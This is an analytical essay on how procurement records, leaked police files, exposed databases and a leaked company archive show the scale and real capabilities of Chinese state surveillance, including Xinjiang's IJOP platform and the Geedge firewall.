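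Procurement specifications sometimes reveal limits that officials would not admit in public. *People's Daily* said Skynet worked at any angle and in any light. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* describes a notice from Liaoning province seeking cameras that could identify car brands with 97 percent certainty by day but only 93 percent at night. In Xiqiao, a town in Guangdong that wanted 300 face recognition cameras in 2019, planners ranked public places by how easily a camera could capture a face. Airport and subway checkpoints ranked highest because people there queue one by one. Pavements, crossings and scenic areas ranked lowest because people there move about in disorder.

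### ChinaFile's 76,375 notices

Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, who could not report on the ground in China, based ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) on the procurement website. They searched it with two lists of keywords. The first contained surveillance terms, from "facial recognition camera" to the names of national programmes such as Sharp Eyes. The second contained offices that watch the public, such as police bureaus, the party commissions that oversee them and the bureaus that receive petitioners, along with the local governments and party committees above them. They counted a notice only if it contained a surveillance term and listed one of these offices in the purchaser field.

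The search found 76,375 notices that officials posted between June 2004 and May 2020, about 7,000 of them with attachments. Because a call for bids does not prove that a purchase took place, Batke and Ohlberg also made a smaller dataset of only award notices, 22,061 in all. It lists more than 8,500 separate state and party offices as buyers. In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of China's total, bought surveillance equipment of some kind.

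One purchase can appear several times in the larger dataset, as a first notice, a modification and an award, so the difference between 76,375 and 22,061 does not mean that most tenders failed. Some tenders also never produced a winner, some offices never posted the result, and officials may have taken some results down.

The records are consistent with official claims about scale. Beijing's five-year plan expected 250 model cities to spend 10 billion yuan on Sharp Eyes between 2016 and 2020. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* counted more than 14.3 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) of purchases that mentioned the programme, in data that are probably incomplete. Award notices containing the phrase "human face" rose from one in 2009 to about 350 in 2018 and 470 in 2019. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* reports that surveillance notices of all kinds grew by nearly 1,900 percent between 2010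 and 2019. Local governments may also have become more diligent about posting their purchases over those years, so the real growth in buying could be smaller.

Most of the errors in the dataset lead to undercounting. It includes only what officials posted and had not removed when ChinaFile looked. Some provinces post carefully and others don't, and offices can buy through other channels. ChinaFile probably missed some attachments. Price data is also incomplete. The Shawan notice listed a budget of zero yuan, but its attachments put the cost at 105.1 million yuan, which a public-private partnership was to pay.

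Deletion is the most serious problem, because officials do not delete at random. Xinjiang has nearly 2 percent of China's people, so its officials would have posted about 1,400 of the notices at the national average rate. ChinaFile found only 176, although the region was then building the most intrusive surveillance in the country. ChinaFile thinks it likely that officials deleted notices after journalists had written about them, though some may never have gone online. An empty search result for a sensitive place is therefore very weak evidence that police there bought nothing. Deletion is also mild evidence that the deleted notices were genuine, since officials have little reason to hide exaggerated claims.

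Some errors make the count too large. A few duplicates may remain among the 22,061 awards, and some keywords have meanings unrelated to surveillance. *Ping'an* is part of the name of Safe Cities, a surveillance programme that began in 2003, but it also means "peaceful" and occurs in many place names. Batke and Ohlberg kept the word in the main search to avoid missing relevant notices. When they compared spending in seven cities, they replaced it with five longer phrases, such as "safe campus", and required a keyword in the notice's title.

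Procurement data are easiest to misread when comparing places. In 2018 the city of Zhoukou, with 11 million people, spent 270 million yuan on surveillance, and Fengtai, a district of Beijing with two million, spent 127 million. Per person, Fengtai spent two and a half times as much, even though its officials may be especially careful about what they put online. The comparison of Zhoukou's surveillance spending with its education budget has a similar weakness. The education figure is about 25 yuan per resident, against about 3,000 in Fengtai, so it can hardly cover all the city's schools and probably leaves out spending by the counties under Zhoukou.

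### Shawan and Chongxin

Planners counted 484 cameras in Shawan in 2017 and proposed 4,791 new ones, all high-definition and networked, including 70 that would recognise faces. Two years later Chongxin, a county in Gansu province, asked for nearly 400 cameras. ChinaFile found that the notice described only five as suitable for face recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple that attracts tourists.

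A Chinese county with thousands of cameras may have few that can recognise passers-by. In Shawan's plan, about one camera in 70 was for faces, and in Chongxin's, about one in 80. National camera totals therefore overstate how many could recognise anyone, at least in small counties in those years.

Still, 70 face recognition cameras can do a lot of harm. Fifty of Shawan's were for mosques, where everyone enters through a door and faces the same way. The county has about 72,000 people from ethnic minorities, mostly Kazakh and Hui, and a camera at the entrance to each mosque would record a large part of the group police most wanted to watch. Police could also later use some of the other 4,721 cameras for face recognition, since the software works with any camera whose picture is sharp enough.

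With Shawan's later notices, we can follow one system further than usual. In December 2017 the police announced that Shenzhen Jiaxinjie Technology had won the contract to build the network, platform and command centres for 105 million yuan. They would then pay the company 17.7 million yuan a year for ten years to maintain them. The maintenance would cost more than the construction, and a government buying only for show would have little reason to agree to that. In 2018 the police set out to buy 82 sets of iris scanners, 52 devices for taking portraits and 32 fingerprint machines. Darren Byler, the anthropologist who wrote ChinaFile's article on the documents, concludes from these notices and dozens of state media reports that the police bought and put into operation significant parts of the planned system.

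The same documents are poor evidence about who made the software. The planners had chosen Face++, Megvii's face recognition algorithm, but the contract went to a different company, and Megvii denies doing business in Xinjiang apart from hotel registration systems. Contracts usually go to middlemen who buy the equipment and pass it on, according to ChinaFile, so a manufacturer's name may appear only deep in an attachment or not at all.

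Notices also show what officials mean by the "coverage" promised under Sharp Eyes. Officials in Shishan, a town near Xiqiao, asked for enough cameras to reach "30 percent coverage", which they defined as 30 per square kilometre, or about 9,900 in all. By that definition, full coverage would be 100 per square kilometre, and Chicago, which had about 50 government cameras per square kilometre in 2018, would be half covered. Other towns defined coverage differently, so two places that both announce full coverage may have very different numbers of cameras.

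### Officials who complain about their own systems

In 2015, ten years after Skynet began, the departments behind Sharp Eyes wrote in their guideline that poor planning and a lack of common standards for connecting and sharing video had "severely restricted" the surveillance system. In 2017, the Shawan planners reported that the county's 484 cameras fed into separate systems and that police had few ways to use cameras owned by others. *People's Daily* published its boasts about Skynet in March 2018.

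Shawan may have been a backward county that the newspaper did not have in mind, but Beijing was also still trying to connect its cameras in 2019. Officials there were looking for a platform that would combine video from some 200,000 cameras under different departments, with room for a million. In Gansu, police wanted officers at the provincial, city and county levels to be able to see the same information. The number of award notices with terms such as "video sharing" and "shared platform" rose every year until the end of 2019. Cities would not need to keep buying these systems if their cameras already worked as one network.

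Complaints in a tender are somewhat less reliable than an engineer's admission at a conference, because planners who want money have a reason to run down what they already own. I would not trust their judgment of how bad the equipment was. But a superior could check whether the 484 cameras fed one system or several, and a false answer would have got the planners the wrong equipment. The complaints are therefore better evidence of how the cameras were connected than any of the publicity.

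Procurement records also go out of date, and officials' spending on a problem is a reason to think it has since shrunk. Samantha Hoffman, then at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ChinaFile that these projects took many years or decades, and that scholars of China tended to assume the work was harder than it was. The Zhangjiakou police dashboard, which covered train seats and ski resort gates, suggests she was at least partly right. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch was more cautious, saying her organisation had documented police forces buying equipment for the Police Cloud but knew much less about whether they had joined up the data.

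### Border regions and data centres

C4ADS, a research group in Washington, published two studies of Chinese government records in 2026. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) covers Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) gives the number of records as 346,298, though the regional figures it lists add up to 900 more. The records cover purchases of every kind, so C4ADS had to search them for surveillance contracts. According to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026), C4ADS used 165 Chinese terms and flagged a record only if it contained at least two, since a word like "biometrics" can appear in a harmless contract.

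In Xinjiang this produced 368 contracts, or about three in every thousand records. Kondi concludes that, across the four regions, police bureaus are the main buyers and are acquiring AI that recognises faces and other bodily features. Kondi also concludes that most suppliers are domestic distributors, and that manufacturers under US sanctions, such as Hikvision and Uniview, still provide much of the equipment. The conclusion about police needs some care, because they were the listed buyer in only 55 of the 368 Xinjiang contracts, or 15 percent. They may still be the largest single group, with the rest spread across many kinds of office, but someone would have to read the other 313 contracts to know how many were for surveillance.

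The number of surveillance contracts a study finds depends heavily on which contracts it counts. Some statistical studies of China's surveillance count every contract with a local police department, border unit or "smart city" office. This captures surveillance purchases whose notices are too brief to mention cameras, but it also includes office supplies, the hiring of assistants and building repairs, which may well make up most of what a police department buys. A police department's count could therefore rise because it replaced its desks, even if its surveillance had not increased.

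A narrower filter removes irrelevant purchases, such as desks, but also loses some real surveillance. C4ADS's rule would miss a notice with only one telltale word. ChinaFile's rule on purchasers would have excluded one of the most intrusive contracts in C4ADS's other study, *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi 2026), because the buyer was a school. No filter can exclude every irrelevant purchase and still catch all real surveillance. A researcher who wants to know whether surveillance spending rose can measure it with both a broad filter and a narrow one, and trust the answer if the two agree. Finding out what surveillance one county can carry out requires reading the documents.

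*Hardwired Repression* is about data centres in Xinjiang. Kondi searched for the term "data centre" in about 420,000 projects approved by local authorities and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary body that runs cities, farms and schools. She then examined two cases and warned readers not to extrapolate from them.

Yanqi Vocational Technical School contracted in October 2024 for a "smart campus" at 796,900 yuan (about $113,000). The order included 15 Hikvision face recognition terminals, five to control access to the cafeteria and ten at building entrances. Each was to hold up to 50,000 faces, identify a person in under 0.2 seconds and send an alert with a photograph when a student broke the curfew. The documents also listed computers with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards, which were too weak to fall under American export controls.

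Everything on that list is ordinary equipment, and checking a student's face at a cafeteria terminal against a school register is far easier than finding a stranger in a crowd. If the school installed the system, it very likely works. Kondi writes that the technology "tracks" the students, which implies it is in use, but the contract establishes only that the school ordered such a system for delivery by March 2025.

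Kondi's other case, China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary, has the same classification problem as the police contracts. Its most expensive contract with the Corps, at about 7.6 million yuan, was for a medical insurance platform, and another was for housing a statistics bureau's servers. She argues that civilian and security work are hard to separate because the company also serves the military and intelligence agencies. That is a fair warning to a foreign supplier, but a medical insurance contract is weak evidence about what the police can do with the data.

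### Price as a test

The price of a contract limits what it can have bought. In January 2022, ahead of the Asian Games in Hangzhou, the counter-terrorism department of the city's police published a tender worth about $85,000 for an intelligence system. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* (2023) reports that the winner, China Oly, included a platform for tracking Uyghur university students, priced at 164,000 yuan (about $23,000). The platform was to follow their movements and warn police of "abnormal" behaviour, such as unusual purchases, use of software to get around internet censorship, or nights spent off campus. The wider system was to calculate a terrorism risk score for each person of concern.

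The bid was two pages long and specified no hardware or software. China Oly copied its description of the student platform from the tender, so the description is not evidence that the company knew how to build the platform. The company also had to finish the project in six months and maintain it for five years. I doubt $23,000 would pay one experienced programmer in Hangzhou for a year, let alone a team that could develop a new method of forecasting terrorism.

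The $23,000 price does not show that the contract was a sham, because a small company could do the work for that amount. Most of the data already existed in the Hangzhou police's "City Brain" platform, which China Oly had helped launch in 2019. Chinese identity cards record the holder's ethnic group, universities could supply lists of students, and hotels report their guests to the police. China Oly mostly had to join a list of Uyghur students to the existing records and write rules for when to send an alert. The price is strong evidence that the system did not make sophisticated predictions, but it is hardly any evidence that the system was not intrusive.

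| Purchase | Price in yuan | What the buyer was to get | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shawan "Safe City", 2017 | 105 million | A county-wide camera network, platform and command centres | ChinaFile |
| Putuo district police, Shanghai, 2025 | About 1.45 million | A system that builds a profile of each person | Chinascope |
| Yanqi school, 2024 | 796,900 | 15 face terminals, computers and alerts | Kondi |
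| Hangzhou student platform, 2022 | 164,000 | Tracking and alerts, using data police already held | IPVM |

If Shawan got all the cameras in its plan, it paid about 22,000 yuan ($3,300) for each, including the poles, cables, platform and command centres. That is a believable price for a system Shawan really meant to build. The Putuo police were willing to pay nine times as much as Hangzhou for similar software. The higher price leaves more room for new development, though the difference might also reflect how much data each force had already linked.

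The test works only when the analyst knows what the buyer already owned. A company may bid low to win later work, and a notice can list a budget of zero for a nine-figure project, as Shawan's did. A high price is even weaker evidence, because police can overpay for software that doesn't work.

### Where tender evidence stops

Procurement records cover the tender and the purchase well, but give only indirect evidence of the later stages among the eight from announcement to effect. A feasibility study that counts existing cameras, or a tender to upgrade old ones with newer AI, is good evidence that the cameras were installed. Maintenance fees and orders for extra equipment suggest that a system is running. Later records occasionally give evidence of accuracy too. In 2019 the Shawan police noted that they needed to "debug" their system so that checkpoints could identify all legal residents without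 manual checks. Two years after the contract was awarded, the system was evidently in place but still failing to recognise some legal residents.

To learn how officers use a system, researchers need people or files from inside it. The Washington Post examined Chinese bidding documents for software that collects posts from Facebook and Twitter, but its reporters could not see the data the systems gathered. *China harvests masses of data on Western targets* (Stars and Stripes, 2022) reports that four people in Beijing who did this work for the government told the reporters about systems that stored the posts in real time.

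Byler also had a witness, Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student who had spent months in a re-education camp and was then under police restrictions in Kuytun, a town 64 kilometres from Shawan. In the summer of 2019 she put her identity card on a scanner at a shopping mall and looked into the camera. An alarm went off and guards pulled her aside because she had left the area where she was allowed to be. Her account is evidence that a checkpoint in Xinjiang was connected to police records and that guards acted on its alerts, which no tender could show. It doesn't establish that the system ran a one-to-many search, since her card alone was enough to identify her.

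Even when an arrest is known, it may be unclear how much the cameras helped. In February 2020 police detained Xu Zhiyong, a civil rights lawyer who had been in hiding for nearly two months. He had stopped using a mobile phone but sometimes went out to eat and exercise. Police may have found him through face recognition, an informer, or an officer who knew his friends. Wang told ChinaFile that looking for proof in such cases was "like trying to find a needle in the sea".

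## What have leaked police files shown about systems in use?

Police write internal files mainly for one another, so the files contain fewer boasts than a press release. A spreadsheet of detainees or the code of a police app can also show what happened after police installed a system, which a tender seldom can. Several such files have leaked from China since 2018, most of them from Xinjiang. Chinese officials have dismissed some as forgeries, so anyone using them has to check that they are genuine.

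### How to authenticate a leaked file

The Aksu List is the best public example of such a check. In August 2020 the Uyghur service of Radio Free Asia, a US government-funded broadcaster, gave Human Rights Watch a spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees". An anonymous source in Xinjiang had supplied it in late 2018. It names more than 2,000 people from part of Xinjiang's Aksu prefecture and gives the date and reason for each detention. Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes how its researchers tested the file.

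The metadata, the information a computer stores about when and how someone made a file, dated the last change to late 2018, which fits the source's account. Anyone can alter metadata in a few minutes, so the match is only weak evidence for that account, though a mismatch would have been stronger evidence against it.

Tracing the people on the list produced much stronger evidence. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as immediate family members. The researchers found 14 of the list's 27 Chinese mobile numbers on the messaging service WeChat, mostly with photos, names and locations that pointed to Uyghurs from Aksu. The most convincing case was a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T. IJOP had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and her entry gave the length of the calls to the second. When the researchers rang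 the number, Ms. T's sister answered. She said police had interrogated Ms. T at about the time of the recorded detention and asked about her sister abroad. A forger would have needed Ms. T's phone records and knowledge of a private interrogation.

Other checks yielded little. Two of the nearly 200 national ID numbers on the list also appeared on a public blacklist run by China's Supreme People's Court. Human Rights Watch noted that this 1 percent rate was consistent with the rate for the Karakax List, another leaked file from Xinjiang, but with so few numbers, anything from zero to five matches would have been consistent with it. The researchers also searched a database of court verdicts for 20 people whose crimes the list records and found none of them. The database has large gaps, so this is only slight evidence against the list, and Human Rights Watch's willingness to publish the failed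 search makes the rest of its account more credible.

Two experts on Xinjiang judged the list authentic based on its language and the lengths of detention. The same source had also supplied recordings with embedded coordinates inside a building complex that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had already identified as a camp.

Researchers can also compare a leaked file with material from another source. In 2019 the Intercept, an American news site, received a 52-gigabyte police database from Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. It included a list of about 50,000 videos, recordings and images that police considered "violent and terrorist". Each entry has a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so identical files have identical codes. The New York Times had separately extracted 73,314 such codes from an app that border police put on travellers' phones. Human Rights Watch found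 in *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) that all but 29 entries in the Urumqi list were also in the border app. That overlap would be very hard to fake without access to the app.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) relied more on expert opinion for the China Cables, a set of secret Xinjiang documents that it published in 2019. According to ICIJ's *About the China Cables Investigation*, linguists and Xinjiang specialists expressed confidence in the documents, and former detainees corroborated the contents. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news", but it would probably have denied genuine ones too. Opinions about style are weaker evidence than a phone call to a detainee's sister, because a forger can copy official language. But the China Cables bulletins, the Aksu List and the police app all show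 the same platform doing the same job.

### The app behind IJOP

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that connects officials to IJOP in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer it. The code carried the copyright notice of a subsidiary of CETC, the state-owned military contractor whose companies supplied the platform. The app's digital certificate, which identifies the developer who signed it, matched that of another app the subsidiary had officially released. This is very strong evidence of the app's origin, because a forger would have needed the company's private signing key.

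CETC said at a press conference in March 2016 that it would build a program to collate data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes a police app that is more like a long form. Officials use it to record details such as a person's height to the centimetre and the colour of their car, and the app links each answer to the person's ID number. Officials also select where they are collecting the information from a menu that includes home visits, the street and "political education camps".

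The app also sends officials to investigate people whom the central system has flagged. Besides heavy use of electricity, the triggers include:

- using a phone registered to somebody else
- leaving the area where one is registered to live without police permission
- having a relative who has obtained a new phone number or has foreign links
- a phone, ID card or vehicle that goes "off-grid"

Officials can themselves report people for donating to mosques, for preaching the Quran without authorisation, or for avoiding their neighbours and not using the front door. The app treats 51 network tools as suspicious, including many virtual private networks, which people use to get around censorship.

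Much of this appears to run on rules of the form "if a, then b". If the driver of a car is not its registered owner, for example, the system tells an official to investigate. Human Rights Watch concluded that IJOP might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised, but its researchers could examine only part of the system because they had no password and never connected to IJOP's servers. They describe the central system as largely a black box. The rules they found are good evidence of what officers saw on their phones in November 2017, the date of the version examined, but weaker evidence of what the servers could do.

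One menu suggests that the platform may not be connected to police systems in the rest of China. When officials look into someone who has gone off-grid, they can record that the person "has left Xinjiang". Human Rights Watch points out that a connected platform would presumably already have had that information.

The app shows how the authorities meant officials to work, but a copy without data cannot show what the officials did. The China Cables and the Aksu List provide evidence of their actions.

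### One week in June 2017

One of the leaked bulletins, dated 25 June 2017, covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang over the preceding six days. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, IJOP flagged 24,412 people as "suspicious" in that time. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", criminally detained 706 and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They had not yet been able to reach another 5,508.

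The Irish Times wrote that the authorities thought almost everyone the system flagged deserved detention or internment. The authorities actually locked up 67 percent of the people flagged, or 87 percent of those they had reached.

A detention rate that high is better evidence that officials rarely overruled IJOP than that the platform was excellent at finding dangerous people. Dangerous people are rare, so honest checks would have cleared most of those it flagged. The rate cannot measure accuracy, because nobody outside the system ever tested whether the detainees had planned anything.

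An official who had worked with IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that the authorities set arrest quotas for every locality, and that officials "began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards and people who argued in the neighbourhood. Later, the same officials became lax. If the system had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. The official said they could never have finished the checks if they had taken them seriously.

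This account complicates the evidence from the week in June, because the same platform could lead to mass detention at one time and meaningless forms at another, depending on what superiors demanded. It also suggests that IJOP's data grew less reliable as tired officials entered false answers.

### The reasons on the Aksu List

The Aksu List shows why officials detained particular people. Officials cited "terrorism" or "extremism" for about one person in ten, without alleging that any of them had committed or planned violence. Only about a fifth of that group had supposedly downloaded or shared extremist material themselves. The rest were related to someone who had done so, or to someone detained on similar grounds. So about 2 percent of the people on the list were detained for allegedly downloading or sharing extremist material.

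Other entries concern ordinary behaviour. One woman had visited the city of Kashgar once and stayed overnight in Hotan once, both in 2013. One man had not paid rent on his land. Another had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. No camera or phone scanner recorded a man's religious studies in the 1980s, so that information must have come from people or old files. The surveillance behind the list relied a good deal on neighbours, paperwork and questioning.

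Officials sent everyone on the list to a camp. The list doesn't include anyone IJOP flagged but officials released, or any dangerous person the system missed, so researchers cannot calculate an error rate from it. The bulletin of 25 June gives the number of people flagged but not the reasons. To evaluate IJOP, researchers would need both for the same place and period.

### Eleven million phone searches

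The Urumqi database contains results from Jingwang Weishi, an app that police forced residents to install. The app compared the files on their phones with a list of banned material. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, it made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones in a city of 3.5 million people. It found banned files on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860.

The best-known finding is that 57 percent of the matched files were ordinary religious material, including readings of every chapter of the Quran. The 57 percent refers to about 1,000 distinct files, not to the people police flagged. Human Rights Watch also analysed the phones, and those figures are quite different. The second column adds up to more than 100 percent because many phones held several kinds of file.

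| Kind of material | Share of matched files | Share of flagged phones |
|---|---|---|
| Common religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome content | Nearly 9% | Nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Overtly political content | Not given | 6% |
| Unidentified | 28% | 48% |

One person with a complete set of Quran recordings could add more than a hundred files to the file count but only one phone to the phone count. A gruesome video that many people shared would add one file but many phones. It is therefore wrong to say that 57 percent of the people flagged had only religious material. Between 12 and 60 percent of the phones had religious files, depending on what was on the phones that Human Rights Watch could not classify.

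Readers could just as easily misread the 42 percent in the police's favour. The violent category includes beheadings by Mexican drug cartels, and having a violent video on a phone is weak evidence that its owner plans an attack. Only 4 percent of the phones held files that called for violence.

Hash matching is simple and very precise. If the app reported a particular recording, the phone almost certainly held an exact copy. The method is also easy to evade, since changing a file even slightly changes its hash. The false positives here were people who did have the file but were no threat to anyone. They came from the list, on which police had put wedding songs, a documentary about the Tiananmen Square massacre and two episodes of a Chinese travel show. Software that found more copies of these files would have produced more false positives.

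### Crude software and mass detention

The leaked files show that IJOP used simple rules and unreliable data, but that officials relied on it to decide whom to detain on a very large scale, interning 15,683 people in one week. The platform's crudeness doesn't mean that the alarm over Xinjiang was overblown, and the number of people interned doesn't show that China had built a formidable AI. Analysts therefore need to judge technical quality and harm separately. They can assess quality by what the software detects and how often it is wrong, and harm by what officials do with the output and whether anyone can stop them.

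The Xinjiang authorities had enough staff to act on poor output. Since 2014 they had sent 200,000 officials from government agencies and state companies to visit and watch households. Neither prosecutors nor courts appear to have reviewed the detentions on the Aksu List, and the detainees had no lawyers. A wrong alert in London usually leads to a few minutes with an officer, but in Aksu it could lead to months in a camp. Ms. T's alert was accurate, because she did receive the calls.

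It is harder to say how much the software mattered. An interviewer in The Diplomat's *What the China Cables Tell Us About Xinjiang* (2019) asked whether the internment campaign could have reached that scale without such advanced technology. The quotas suggest that officials would have filled the camps anyway, as they did with drunkards. But without the software, a village official would not have known that Ms. T had received four foreign calls, or how long they lasted. IJOP probably widened the pool of suspects, delivered names faster than officials could have found them and made the choices look scientific. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch called such platforms "a pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for repression. Her description seems right about the predictions, but it understates how useful the records were.

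### Databases that nobody secured

Some police data has become public without a leaker, because a contractor or building manager left it on a server without a password. In *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers*, Mozur and Krolik (2019) examined several such databases for the New York Times, most of which held live records.

One database came from the apartment complex in Zhengzhou where police matched phones to faces. They used four cameras and two boxes that collected identification codes from passing phones. In four days the equipment detected more than 67,000 phones and about 8,700 distinct faces. The system made 3,000 matches, with varying degrees of confidence, covering about a third of the faces but fewer than one in twenty of the phones. The records show that police had installed and connected the equipment and that it was collecting data, but nobody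 checked how many of the matches were right. After the reporters asked surveillance companies about the system, a construction crew took it down.

At Shijiachi, a housing complex in eastern China, management had replaced key cards with face recognition at the request of the police. An open server held the ID numbers, family status and Communist Party membership of 482 residents, along with the times when people who used the cameras came and went. Nearby networks held data on 8,570 people in 31 other residences. This was also a working system, but when reporters visited in November 2019, residents had propped open several doors with wire and plywood. The database would therefore have recorded the movements only of people who still let the cameras scan them.

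In the third case, a salesman gave a demonstration with live data. He worked for Shenfenbao, a contractor with access to guest records from about 1,200 hotels in Xiamen. He searched for a common name and found three guests, with their room numbers and check-in times. That is strong evidence that the hotel records were connected and searchable. The company also offered software to flag women who checked into several hotels in one night, on suspicion of prostitution, but the search did not test whether that software worked.

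Mozur and Krolik wrote that it was unclear how well police were using their new capabilities. An exposed database can show what a system collects, but it rarely records the arrests that followed.

### The platform for tracking foreigners

The Zhangjiakou dashboard is harder to classify. As NetAskari wrote in *Sharp Eyes*, it was a test system with no live feed, and parts of it held only placeholder text. Every person in it had the same "risk level" of 63 percent, so the score was evidently a dummy value. The software had become unstable, and nobody seemed to be maintaining it.

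The personal records, however, were largely real. They covered nearly all the foreign journalists based in Beijing around 2021 and included passport numbers, private phone numbers and photographs like those officials take at visa renewals. Few people outside the government could have assembled that collection. NDTV's *How China's Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes*, which summarises a New York Times investigation from August 2026, adds that the platform held almost 12,000 entries, covering more than 700 foreigners living in the city and over 300 foreign reporters, some of whom had never been there. A log showed recent logins by several police stations. The Times also linked the platform to Origin Dynamic, a Beijing company that sells surveillance equipment to police and had patented a nearly identical design in 2023.

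Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent of the Telegraph, found her file on the platform. HRIC (2026), the weekly brief of the group Human Rights in China, reports that the file marked her as "trackable" and recorded her 78 times at one intersection. The count could come from real camera records copied into the test system, or it could be sample data attached to a real name. Matching a sighting to a day when Yan remembered being there would help show which. There is stronger evidence that the ski resort data are real, because NetAskari recognised acquaintances who had recently skied in the area.

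Most likely, a contractor built a prototype and filled it with real government records, perhaps so that officers could try it. If so, the platform is strong evidence that someone had already combined visa, train and ski resort data, but only weak evidence that Zhangjiakou police followed foreigners in real time, and no evidence that anyone could predict what those foreigners would do.

NetAskari also found a dashboard that was almost certainly a mock-up. It was presented as a provincial "holographic archive" and displayed criminal records, hospital visits and social contacts. *Tracking China's mass surveillance capabilities via abandoned online dashboards* gives the evidence that it was a mock-up. The people in it were invented, including a drug user with the Chinese equivalent of the name John Smith, and a single file in the code contained all their data. The server was in the United States,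 another copy was labelled "DEMO", and nothing linked the site to a company or a police force. It might have been a student's homework. The two dashboards offered similar functions, so an analyst who looked only at the screens could not have told which one contained real people's data.

Some retellings soon left out the platform's test status. StratNews Global's *Leaked Files Reveal China's Vast Foreign Surveillance Network* does not mention it, and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *China's AI Surveillance Platform Tracks Foreigners and Journalists* (2026) says the authorities "have deployed" the platform.

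Chinese police may still be able to track foreign reporters even though this platform was a prototype. In *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (2025), NetAskari recalls reporting trips to Xinjiang and other sensitive areas where police found the reporters surprisingly quickly and plainclothes officers sometimes met them at the station. The article also describes poor data entry by local officers as a past weakness of police systems. Police could have tracked those reporters with hotel registrations, train bookings and a few phone calls.

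### One place, one date, one leaker

Every file described here covers a particular place, and most of the detailed ones cover Xinjiang, where the authorities went much further than elsewhere. The Aksu List comes from an area where 80 percent of residents are Uyghur. There is some evidence that the platform spread. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC built an IJOP system in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, for 281 million yuan (about $43 million), but Human Rights Watch could not establish how police there used it. In southern Xinjiang, sending two-thirds of the people flagged to detention took camps, quotas and an official campaign, so that figure cannot be applied to Yinchuan just because the software has the same name.

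The files are also old. The app dates from 2017 and the Aksu List from 2018. In 2017 CETC opened a laboratory in Urumqi with police researchers to study how people interact and look for patterns in their behaviour, so IJOP's successors may no longer rely on simple rules. Even for 2017, a single week is a risky basis for an annual estimate, because nobody knows whether that week was typical and the official's account suggests that the pace changed sharply. Multiplying 15,683 by 52 gives about 816,000 people a year, but that total is uncertain even though it looks plausible beside estimates of up to a million detainees.

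Leaks may exaggerate how often an alert led to detention, because leakers choose what to take. An official horrified by the camps is more likely to copy a list of detainees than a month of reports in which officers found nothing wrong. To protect the leaker, Human Rights Watch concealed the exact location of the Aksu List and some of its dates and numbers, so outsiders cannot repeat all of its checks.

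Dashboards found in exposed databases have the opposite bias and probably make Chinese police software look cruder than it is. Researchers find these databases because nobody secured them, and a contractor's forgotten test server is more likely to be open than the ministry's own system.

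## What have leaked company files shown about censorship and monitoring products?

Police files record what officers did with a system, but seldom how well it worked. The company that built it knows more about that from its fault reports, customer dealings and code. In September 2025, all three became public for one Chinese supplier, Geedge Networks.

Geedge sells equipment that governments use to censor and monitor the internet. Fang Binxing, the chief architect of the Great Firewall, China's national internet censorship system, founded the company in 2018. He drew many of its engineers from MESA, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research body. Wu notes in *Geedge & MESA Leak* that Zheng Chao, who helped form MESA in 2012, became Geedge's chief technology officer, and that many of the lab's staff and students also wrote code for the company.

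The main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway (TSG), sits inside an internet provider's network. It uses deep packet inspection, which means examining passing traffic to identify the website or app it belongs to. It then blocks, slows or records the traffic according to the customer's rules.

### What leaked

Enlace Hacktivista, a group of activist hackers, published the files on 11 September 2025. They total 572 GiB, but about four-fifths of that is a store of Linux software packages. The more useful parts are 60 GiB of the laboratory's source code, 47 GiB of internal papers and work logs, and 2.6 GiB of project tickets, in which engineers report faults and track tasks.

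The digital security laboratory InterSecLab learned of the files around December 2024 and spent about ten months checking and analysing them with partner organisations, according to Anonymous Network Community's *The Internet Coup* (2025). The security company S2W found that timestamps suggest the breach happened in late November 2024, so the files describe Geedge as it was two years ago.

### From a list of functions to a working firewall

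InterSecLab's summary of what TSG can do, quoted by OSnews, lists functions including following mobile phone users in real time, analysing the traffic around a protest, giving individual users reputation scores and infecting their devices with malware. The list resembles a sales brochure, but unlike a brochure, the leak gave outsiders several things to check it against.

The project tickets are useful because engineers wrote them for colleagues who had to fix something, and nobody has a commercial reason to invent the kind of fault they describe. In one ticket, an upgrade to AppSketch, a database that helps the firewall recognise apps, made the firewall's core program restart.

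Geedge's papers also identify its customers. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* lists Kazakhstan as the company's first foreign government customer, followed by Ethiopia in about 2021 and by Pakistan and Myanmar in 2023. The files also include deployment timelines and records of dealings with officials, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. These are stronger evidence than a client list, which could include customers a company only hopes to win. In Myanmar, the files place Geedge's hardware in the data centres of Frontiir, an internet provider. Frontiir denied helping with censorship or surveillance, so the location of the equipment is better documented than Frontiir's role in using it.

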